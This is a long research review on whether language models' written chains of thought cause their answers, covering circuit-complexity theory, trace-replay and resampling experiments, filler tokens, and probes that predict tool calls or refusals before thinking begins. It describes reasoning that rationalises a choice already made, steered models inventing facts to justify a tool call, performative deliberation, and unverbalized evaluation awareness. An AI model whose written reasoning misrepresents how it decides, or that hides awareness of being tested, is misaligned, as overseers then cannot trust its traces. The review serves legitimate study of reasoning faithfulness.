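A written token conveys at most 17 bits, because it is chosen from a vocabulary of about 129,000, whereas a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Later positions can read the rest of the state through the stored keys and values, but only at layers above the one that produced it. If a computation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, some of its intermediate results have to pass through the text. This argument does not require the text to state those results in a form that a human would understand.

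### The theorem and its assumptions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the argument precise using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Let n be the length of the input and T(n) a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Their main theorem is

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

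The left side is the set of problems that circuits with roughly T(n) gates can solve. The right side is the set of problems that transformers with a constant number of layers can solve by first writing roughly T(n) tokens. The other two entries mean that the hidden state's size grows like log n and that numerical precision stays constant.

The proof uses one written token per gate. The position encoding specifies the next gate and the two earlier values that gate takes as input. Attention fetches those values, the feed-forward block applies the gate, and the model writes the result. Suppose the circuit computes "B and not A", with A = 0 and B = 1. The model first writes 1 for "not A", then combines that 1 with B and writes 1 for the whole expression. The model reads each written value back in at the bottom layer, so a few layers are enough for a circuit of any depth.

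Without written steps, the same transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth can handle. Deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones is outside this class. If the transformers compute with somewhat more precise numbers, the limit is TC⁰, where the circuits may also contain gates that take a majority vote. Writing only about log n tokens for an input of length n doesn't raise either limit, because there are so few possible traces that a circuit could try them all in parallel.

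The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also allows a different network for each input length, and assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while inputs grow without limit. Li, Liu and colleagues also rely on a standard but unproved conjecture, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, to show that some serial problems can't be solved without a trace. The theorem doesn't establish whether a 60-layer model needs a trace to answer a particular exam question.

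Their experiments test the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the model must work out where five objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each step could solve the task with only a few layers. To check whether these models did better simply because they received more information in training, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a third group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without writing them down and reading them back. This group did much worse than the models that wrote, which suggests that the benefit comes from feeding the intermediate results back into the model.

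### Addition with carries

School addition is a familiar procedure in which each step depends on the last. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry coming in. Then

rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

yᵢ = rᵢ mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋

where yᵢ is the digit to write and cᵢ₊₁ the carry to pass on. For 2,647 + 1,356, the units give 13, so the digit is 3 and the carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, the hundreds 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, and the thousands 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, for a total of 4,003. If the first number were 2,643, no column would carry and the total would be 3,999. The first digit of the answer thus depends on the last digits of the question. A model that answers at once has to resolve all the carries before it writes anything, whereas one that writes out the columns can handle one carry at a time.

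Addition doesn't strictly need this procedure, however. A column starts a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes along a carry it receives if they add up to 9. In the example, the units column starts a carry and the next two pass it along. A circuit can check every such combination of columns at once, so a transformer can in principle add without a trace. No such shortcut is known for tracking the five objects through their rearrangements. Experiments on addition can therefore show whether a model uses its written steps, but not that it needs them.

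Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds numbers of two, four and six digits. The developers of this open model released a checkpoint after each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Dalton did not use the Think version because its traces became unmanageably long. The Instruct version writes its reasoning as part of an ordinary response, without an end-of-thinking token, so this reasoning may work differently from a reasoning model's trace.

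Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% on the problems the model finished both with and without reasoning. The changes at the two earlier checkpoints, +5.0 and −2.6 percentage points, were not statistically significant. The difference between the first and last checkpoints' gains was not significant either, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made the reasoning more useful.

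### Giving one checkpoint another's trace

If the written steps produce the answer, a model given better steps should answer better. Dalton gave each of three checkpoints traces written by the others, cut off just before the final answer. On 77 problems that all three had worked through to the end, every checkpoint was more accurate with traces from the final checkpoint, and the three did about equally well with any given set of traces.

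A second experiment used 100 problems, mostly with two-digit numbers, and only the first and last checkpoints. The first checkpoint got 89% right with its own traces and 96% with the last checkpoint's. The last checkpoint got 91% and 95% with the same two sets of traces. Without any trace, the two checkpoints scored 99% and 98%. On these easy problems, the written steps, if anything, made the answers worse.

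On ten problems, both checkpoints answered correctly without a trace, but the first checkpoint had written a trace leading to a wrong answer. When Dalton supplied that trace, the first checkpoint gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The last checkpoint gave it seven times and the correct answer three times. The wrong trace therefore usually overrode a correct answer that the model could produce without it. However, the models may have copied digits from the trace rather than calculated with its steps, since a nearly finished trace contains most of the answer.

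Dalton also cut traces after each heading, sentence or calculation and asked for the answer immediately. In traces that ended correctly, accuracy was often high at the prompt, fell sharply after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. To measure when an answer becomes stable, Dalton defined the commitment point as

k* = min {k : Aⱼ = 1 for every j ≥ k}

where Aⱼ is 1 if the answer at cut j is correct. If the readings at six cuts are right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, then k* is the fourth cut, even though the model could already answer at the first. Halfway through the trace, between 0% and 18.8% of cases had reached this point, depending on the length of the numbers and on which checkpoints wrote and read the trace. At 80% of the way through, the range was 0% to 44.4%, and at the end it was 40.0% to 84.4%.

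We would expect late commitment if the model assembled its answer from the written steps. But the interruption itself may cause some of the drop in the middle, since an interrupted model can easily reply with the result of the column it just worked out instead of the total. The definition of commitment also requires every later answer to be correct, so a model that settled on a wrong total would count as never having committed.

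Hiding parts of the text gives more direct evidence that the model uses the written carries. Dalton had the checkpoints continue from partial traces while blocking their attention to chosen passages. Hiding only the line that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line, presumably because the previous line often stated the carry too. Hiding both lines reduced the final checkpoint's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. The first checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1% with both lines hidden and to 89.3% with a random pair hidden. The model often got other columns wrong too, or failed to finish, so losing the carry may explain only part of the drop.

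Similar attempts to change the carry inside the network failed. Probes could predict an incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Steering along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer. Patching in hidden states from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted total in 64 test pairs. The network may spread the carry over more positions or layers than these interventions reached. In this model, the evidence that carries affect the answer is stronger for written carries than for those the probes decoded.

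### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences in a reasoning trace affect the answer. They used a reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and chose ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

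To test a sentence, they resample 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. The model's replacement for the sentence sometimes says the same thing in other words, which would make an important sentence look unimportant. They therefore convert sentences into vectors that represent their meaning and keep only the replacements that are sufficiently different. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

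importance = Σₐ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

where p(a) is the share of continuations reaching answer a with the sentence in place, and p′(a) the share without it. If 90% reach B and 10% reach C with the sentence, but they split evenly without it, the importance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the shares are the same with and without the sentence, it is 0.

This is strong causal evidence. Since all the continuations share the same text up to the sentence, any difference in the answers beyond sampling noise must come from the sentence and what the model writes after it.

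Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, had the largest effects. Sentences that carry out calculations made up about a third of the text but had smaller effects. Under forced answering, however, calculations caused the largest shifts. The two methods measure different things. A calculation can supply the number the model needs to answer immediately, but once the model has chosen a plan, it may be bound to do that calculation anyway.

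One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The share of continuations that reach 19 declines over sentences 6 to 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits, and the model later works out why 20 was wrong. Forced answering does not detect the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a better method but has not yet carried it out.

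Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with two measures based on attention. Planning, uncertainty and checking sentences also received the most attention from certain attention heads. When the researchers blocked attention to a sentence, the effects on later sentences correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at 0.20 on average. Close agreement was unlikely because resampling includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects.

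The choice of problems limits how far the findings extend. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 problems and selected ten because the model's answers to them varied between runs. The model's hidden states before the first thinking token are the same in every run on a given problem, so the model had not fixed its answers to these ten in advance. On a question that the model gets right every time, no single sentence could have much effect by this measure. This view is most relevant to harder questions, on which the answer emerges gradually.

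### Gains from meaningless tokens

Extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless. The network computes another set of hidden states for each one before it answers, so some of the benefit of a trace might come from its length rather than its content.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A written solution lists the sum of every pair and looks for a third string that cancels it. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a mixture of these solutions and versions that replaced the working with dots.

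On lists of 12 strings, the model was right every time when it had dots before the answer. A model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to chance, despite five times as many passes through the training data. Pfau and colleagues then retrained only the last attention layer of the first model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, which suggests that the hidden states at the dots contained useful intermediate computation.

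Whether the model learned to use the dots depended on the design of the written solutions in its training examples. The model can compute all the pair sums independently, so different dots can handle different pairs. When the training examples instead contained solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the model almost never learned to use the dots. Training on dots alone didn't work either.

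Dots also cannot replace a long serial trace, because every dot is the same and so carries no intermediate result back to the first layer of the network. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler tokens remains within TC⁰, even if the number of tokens grows polynomially with the input. Filler adds room for parallel work but, unlike informative tokens, does not allow longer chains of dependent steps.

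This experiment used a tiny model with special training, and earlier tests found no benefit from filler in the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Newer and larger models do benefit, even without training on filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gave models five examples in the prompt and placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The table shows accuracy without and with filler. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so the experimenters suppressed its ordinary thinking with an empty thinking block.

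| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | not given | not given |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Find a letter in a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | not given |
| Solve linked equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

A typical equation problem asks for 3y − 79, given that x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Reaching the answer, 164, takes only a few dependent steps, which could plausibly fit into one pass through about 60 layers. Filler placed before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. When Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself, using 25 counting tokens, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%.

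The hidden states at these positions contained results specific to the question. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. They copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question into the second. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model output it in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both questions, so the text could not have carried this information.

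Filler and written reasoning nevertheless seem to work differently. Brauer and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states to see which tokens each state favoured. With filler, the intermediate values for the linked equations appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered directly, but spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the distinction between adding room and adding steps, although Brauer and colleagues describe their evidence as a visual comparison on a single task.

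The filler results weaken the inference that when a trace improves accuracy, its content caused the improvement. On a problem with few dependent steps, part of the gain could come from the extra positions. Separating the two effects requires comparing real traces with filler of the same length. Pfau and colleagues did this on an easier puzzle about pairs, where accuracy was 95.1% with written working, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with an immediate answer. The theory predicts a much larger gap between written working and filler on problems with long chains.

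### Training on irrelevant traces

A trace can also consist of proper reasoning steps that have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems for which a formal solver could check both the steps and the solution. Some models learned from correct traces and others from corrupted traces whose steps were unrelated to the problem. The two groups performed about equally well, and the models trained on corrupted traces did better on problems unlike those in training. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution.

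The usual meaning of the steps cannot explain why these models outperform models trained on solutions alone. The better-performing models may have used the extra positions for hidden computation, as with filler tokens, or learned something useful from the form of the traces. A valid-looking trace from such a model is therefore poor evidence of how it found its solution.

It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, which learn from text in which the steps usually do bear on the conclusion. Some related evidence comes from earlier findings, cited by Li, Liu and colleagues, that step-by-step prompting still helps when the worked examples in the prompt contain incorrect reasoning. But those examples mainly show the model what kind of response to write, and the model still writes its own steps for the new problem. Dalton's replay experiment changed the steps for the problem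 itself, and wrong steps led Olmo-3 to wrong answers on problems it could solve without them. That is hard to explain if the content of the steps didn't affect its answers.

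## The view that the choice is made before the thinking

A reasoning model processes the whole prompt through all of its layers before it writes its first thinking token. That may be enough to settle a choice that depends on only a few steps. Esakkiraja and colleagues argue that models often decide whether to call an external tool before they start thinking, and other researchers report similar results for refusals and yes-or-no questions.

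A hidden state could make one choice more likely without making it final. Probes can detect this early leaning, but researchers need other experiments to find out whether the thinking could still have changed the choice.

### Predicting the choice before the first thinking token

When2Call, a benchmark from Nvidia, gives a model a request and a list of available tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that the tools can't do the job. Esakkiraja and colleagues grouped these responses into two categories, tool call and no tool call. They built a second test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), with some requests that a supplied tool can handle and some that none can. They trained separate linear probes at nine positions to predict whether the model would actually call a tool.

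Just before the first thinking token, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. Predictability then fell to a low point about 5% of the way into the trace and rose to nearly perfect by the last thinking token.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the thinking, but it could also come from differences in what the probe reads. Before the thinking, the probe always reads the same point in the chat format. At 5% of the trace, it may read the middle of a tool's name in one case and a full stop in another. This variation would probably make a probe that reads a single position less accurate, even if the model had not become less certain.

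The early probe's prediction matched the prediction at the last thinking token more than 80% of the time. If a model calls a tool in 57% of cases, two unrelated predictions with that same rate would agree about 51% of the time, so the early signal is substantial. The two predictions still disagreed in less than a fifth of cases. In some of these the early probe may have been wrong, and in others the thinking may have changed the choice.

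Refusals can also often be predicted at the start of thinking. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models thousands of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Four classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, was 0.763 to 0.878.

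To see where this signal comes from, Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of hidden states lie:

J = |μ_R − μ_C|² / (variance within refusals + variance within compliances)

where μ_R and μ_C are the average states for refusals and compliances. If the states were single numbers averaging 3 for refusals and 1 for compliances, with a variance of 1 in each group, J would be 4/2 = 2. During the thinking, J was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Within the prompt, it stayed low until the last few positions and then rose sharply.

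An early decision would produce this peak at the end of the prompt, but so would a good summary of the request. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last positions are the first that can combine information from the entire request.

For some questions, a probe can predict a model's answer almost perfectly before the model starts reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models that write their reasoning as part of the response. They used a probe to predict each model's eventual yes or no from the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The answer options were in random order, so the probe could not succeed just by predicting the letter A or B.

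On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the AUROC was between 0.988 and 1.000. On logical deduction, where the model must work out the order of several objects, it was only 0.688 to 0.878. Reasoning also helped most on deduction. Gemma 2 9B, for example, improved from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction when it reasoned first, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. We would expect this pattern if models settle easy questions while reading them and work out harder ones in writing.

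Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than the ordinary models' on the other three tasks. They suspect that reasoning models settle more of the answer during the trace.

### What the prompt alone predicts

All of these outcomes are binary, and visible features of the prompt may largely determine them. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool controls the volume, a reader can predict that the model won't call the tool. A probe could make the same prediction from a hidden state that represents the mismatch between the request and the tool, even if the model has not yet decided whether to call it.

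The natural check is to train a classifier on the text of the prompt and see how much the hidden state adds. Most of these studies do not include this check.

| Choice | AUROC before or at the first thinking token | Text-only comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not | Above 0.90 | None reported |
| Refuse or comply | 0.84 to 0.95 | First thinking token only, 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Judge whether a sentence is anachronistic | 0.99 to 1.00 | None reported |
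| Judge whether a conclusion follows | 0.69 to 0.88 | None reported |
| Speak or stay silent in a conversation | 0.66 | Words of the prompt, 0.63 |

For comparison, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier in the refusal study on the identity of the first thinking token, and it performed close to chance. For Olmo-3-7B-Think the AUROC was exactly 0.500, as it would be if every trace began with the same word. The signal therefore does not come from that word, but it could still come from the request. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways. Ri and colleagues also tested each kind separately, but requests of the same kind can still vary in how alarming they sound.

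The last row of the table comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking might be useful, for example, if the group has just accepted a false claim. Before the thinking, a linear probe predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt, giving more weight to rarer ones, reached 0.631, and the margins of error overlap. After the thinking, the probe reached 0.976.

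Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to give its decision without thinking first. In that version, a probe at the same position in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. An early decision is therefore easy to detect in this model when there is one, so the weak early result was not due to a weak probe.

Their controls also show how a study can overstate an early signal. In the full dataset, examples that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could learn to tell these sources apart without detecting any decision. When Mendi and Bent compared only examples from the same kind of scenario, most of the apparent early signal disappeared. The BFCL test of tool calls has a similar weakness, since the requests that have a suitable tool come from one set and those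 that don't come from another.

The result is limited to one model and a test set of short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the hidden states before the thinking carried some information beyond the text, though much less than those after it. The task may also be harder to do without thinking than judging whether a tool fits a request.

Even a prompt-only classifier is a fairly lenient test. A classifier that counts words misses much of what a request means, so a probe on the model's hidden states could beat it just because those states represent the meaning better. A stricter test would train a second probe to predict the same choice from the hidden states of a different model given the same prompt. If the second probe did equally well, the first would more likely be detecting something about the prompt than the first model's decision.

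Some outcomes are hard to predict early. A model has *unverbalized* evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't say so in its text. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model will emit a marker of this awareness worked best just before the reasoning began. Even at that point, the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with chance.

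### Steering the choice

If the early signal plays a causal role, changing it should change the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this by steering with h′ = h + αv, where v is their tool-call vector, calculated from the hidden states just before the thinking. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. For each direction, they used 100 new cases in which the model had originally made the opposite choice. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed at the strongest setting. This was α = ±12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was ±30 because the hidden states are much larger.

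| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, with thinking | Calls prevented, without thinking | Calls induced, with thinking | Calls induced, without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | not available | 21% | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | not available | 79% | not available |

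The vector from the unrelated true-or-false task changed 0% of choices, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But when Cox and colleagues used random directions at right angles to their probe, large changes did flip some answers. The flip rates levelled off at around 50%, as we would expect if a disrupted model guesses between two options. The probe direction still flipped more answers, most clearly in the larger models.

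In one of the induced tool calls, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes in its trace that it has no function for playing music, and it tells the user so. With steering at α = 12, it again writes that the tool only adjusts the volume and that the user wants a song, but then reasons that the right action must be to set the volume to 100 and calls the tool.

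Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered responses with the originals. On When2Call, the two judges gave the same label to 58 of the 62 cases in which steering induced Qwen3-4B to make a tool call. They labeled 53 responses as mainly inventing facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and five as noting a real obstacle but dismissing it.

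When steering instead prevented a tool call, the most common label for changed cases on the same benchmark was longer and more hesitant deliberation. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model generated nearly three times as much text, including doubts about whether it also needed the name of the state, and then requested more information. This difference may partly reflect the task. No sound argument supports calling a tool that doesn't fit, so a model has to invent something to justify the call. There is nearly always some reason to ask another question.

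These examples suggest that a trace can rationalise a choice already made, but the experiment doesn't establish that the choice came first. Although v comes from hidden states before the thinking, Esakkiraja and colleagues added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it then generated. The vector therefore also acted directly on the reasoning and the final decision. In the Baby Shark case, it may have changed the reasoning first, which then led to the tool call.

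The comparison between modes gives some support to this reading. At the strongest setting, steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's choices with thinking than without it in all four comparisons. This difference would have no obvious explanation if the early state fixed the choice and the trace only justified it. If steering also works through the reasoning, a longer trace gives it more opportunities to change the choice. However, the two modes use different prompts and may start from different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

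Steering also worked best on cases where the model had originally thought for longer. When Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to induce a call by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the original traces averaged 420 tokens in cases where steering changed the choice and 158 in cases where it didn't. Traces for the changed cases were longer in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, although the difference was negligible in one. Perhaps the models were less settled on these cases before the thinking, and so easier to steer.

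Cox and colleagues have the same problem because they also steered at every generated token, which they acknowledge could have biased the final answer directly. Some of their steered responses give correct premises and then a conclusion that contradicts them, such as stating that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejecting the claim that they are. Steering the last few tokens could have produced those answers, but the written reasoning cannot have. A clean experiment would alter the hidden states only before the thinking starts.

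Cox and colleagues found that steering had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. The lack of an effect may therefore be due more to the steering method than to how reasoning models work.

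### Whether the thinking can still change the choice

We can also test this view by changing the text of the thinking. Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, a safety method that inserts "Let's think about safety first." at the beginning of the thinking. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The added sentence comes after the prompt, so the hidden states before the thinking were the same with and without it and therefore did not determine the outcome in this model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same sentence changed both rates by only about four percentage points.

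Cox and colleagues changed the reasoning more drastically. On questions about anachronisms, replacing a correct chain of reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, so the models rarely needed to write out the reasoning. Replacing it with a similar chain containing a mistake changed 52% to 78%, so contrary reasoning often overrode the answer the models would have given without it.

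Both experiments use text that the model didn't choose to write. The model's own reasoning might almost never contradict its early leaning, and Ri and colleagues give some evidence for this. In each model, between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between sentences leaning towards refusal and sentences leaning towards compliance. They sampled 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. Most of this apparent deliberation was therefore performative, although the switches that had an effect usually moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

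They also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the thinking. They cut each trace at that point, sampled eight final responses, and scored the disagreement among them as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average score was below 0.2 in every model.

This result is weaker evidence for a decision before the thinking than it may seem, because the score only compares responses that continue the same trace. Suppose a model writes eight traces for one prompt, of which four always lead to refusal and four always lead to compliance. Every trace scores 0, even though both outcomes were equally likely given the prompt and the outcome only became fixed during the first fifth of the thinking. To test whether the decision comes before the thinking, researchers would need to report how often separate traces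 for the same prompt end differently, since those traces all start from the same hidden state.

Turning thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for most prompts, but changed it for 3% to 30% of them, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, three of the four models complied more often with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

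In one memorable case, thinking barely helps. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 responses under five different system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking, but even with thinking, 85% to 100% of the sampled responses under each system prompt recommended walking. (An earlier run had seemed to show that thinking helped more. Most of that improvement disappeared when Jo raised the length limit, because many traces had been cut off before the model could give its wrong answer.)

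A model can repeat a mistake in its reasoning without having committed to it beforehand. To look for an early commitment, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, and asked it whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". On hidden states from unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "walk" in 4 of 23 cases. On hidden states from just before the recommendation in the car-wash responses, it answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, including five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving.

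Jo calls these results preliminary, and they are weaker evidence on this question than the paper's title suggests. When the model uses thinking, the position just before the recommendation comes after the trace. At the start of the response, before any reasoning, the oracle chose "walk" for only 6 of the 16 responses that later recommended it. The difference between the two positions wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't show whether the leaning grew during the response or was there throughout.

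The oracle was also sensitive to wording. Given hidden states that included the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when Jo named the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give. The unrelated prompts, which covered subjects such as philosophy and recipes, also don't show how the oracle would respond to questions about very short trips in general. A better baseline would be a similar question to which the model reliably answers "drive".

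## The view that hidden states hold knowledge the model does not use

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models often keep checking an answer when their hidden states already indicate that it is right. Two studies from 2026 make the stronger claim that when an ordinary model reasons to a wrong answer, its hidden states often still contain the information it needed to find the right one.

To show that a model has knowledge it doesn't use, researchers need both a successful probe and evidence that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information the probe finds. They also need to be sure that the knowledge was already in the model and didn't come from the labelled answers used to train the probe.

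### Probing intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues collected traces from QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The models worked on maths problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AIME, and on multiple-choice logic questions from KnowLogic.

Their procedure splits a trace into paragraphs and starts a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then checks each chunk for an answer to the problem and compares any answer it finds with the correct one. The procedure merges a chunk that has no answer with the nearest chunk that has one. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 4 or 6, "Wait, 12 is on both lists" would start a second chunk. The first chunk would be labeled "incorrect" for its answer of 41, and the second "correct" for its answer of 33.

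The probe reads e, the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk, and computes the probability that the chunk's answer is correct:

p = sigmoid(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which skip the middle step. For each model and dataset, they kept the smallest of the ten probes with the highest validation accuracy. The probe they kept was linear in 15 of the 24 cases, so the signal is often easy to extract.

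The probes separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, although one of their tables gives 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic. The probes generally did better on larger models and on maths problems. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, the AUROC was above 0.9, but that figure comes from only 104 chunks on 25 problems, so a few problems could change it considerably.

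They also say that the calibration error is below 0.1, but their results include values of up to 0.14. A probe can also have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had an error of 0.03. It recognised 99% of the correct answers, but its F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.49, which implies it caught very few of the wrong ones. If 83% of answers are correct, a probe that gives every answer a score of 0.83 has a calibration error of zero but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

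If the states contained a general signal that an answer is right, a probe trained on one kind of problem should work on another. Transfer between maths and logic was uneven. Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.76 on the logic questions, depending on the model. Probes trained on logic ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 on maths, and their calibration errors reached 0.36. Even within maths, the QwQ-32B probe trained on MATH reached only 0.55 on GSM8K. (It is hard to say how much each probe lost by changing dataset. For five of the six models, the published tables repeat the same three baseline scores, apparently by mistake.)

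These scores also pool answers from many problems. A probe could do well by detecting easy problems, on which most intermediate answers are correct, or by using cues in the wording that a text-only classifier would also find. To indicate when the model should stop, its hidden states would have to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one within the same trace, and the pooled AUROC doesn't isolate that ability.

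### Signals before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues also probed hidden states from earlier in each chunk to predict whether the coming answer would be right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 percentage points lower at 10% of the way through a chunk, 10 points lower at the halfway point, and 5 points lower at 95%. They conclude that the hidden states encode whether an answer is correct before the model has written it.

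That makes the early accuracies 65% and 69%, which are low given how often this model was right. About 77% of the answers in its MATH training data were correct, and the published accuracy, precision and recall imply a share of roughly 70% in the test data. Always predicting "correct" would therefore have been about as accurate as the probe was in the first half of a chunk. The probe was trained with extra weight on wrong answers, which lowers accuracy somewhat, so the early states may contain more information than these accuracies indicate.

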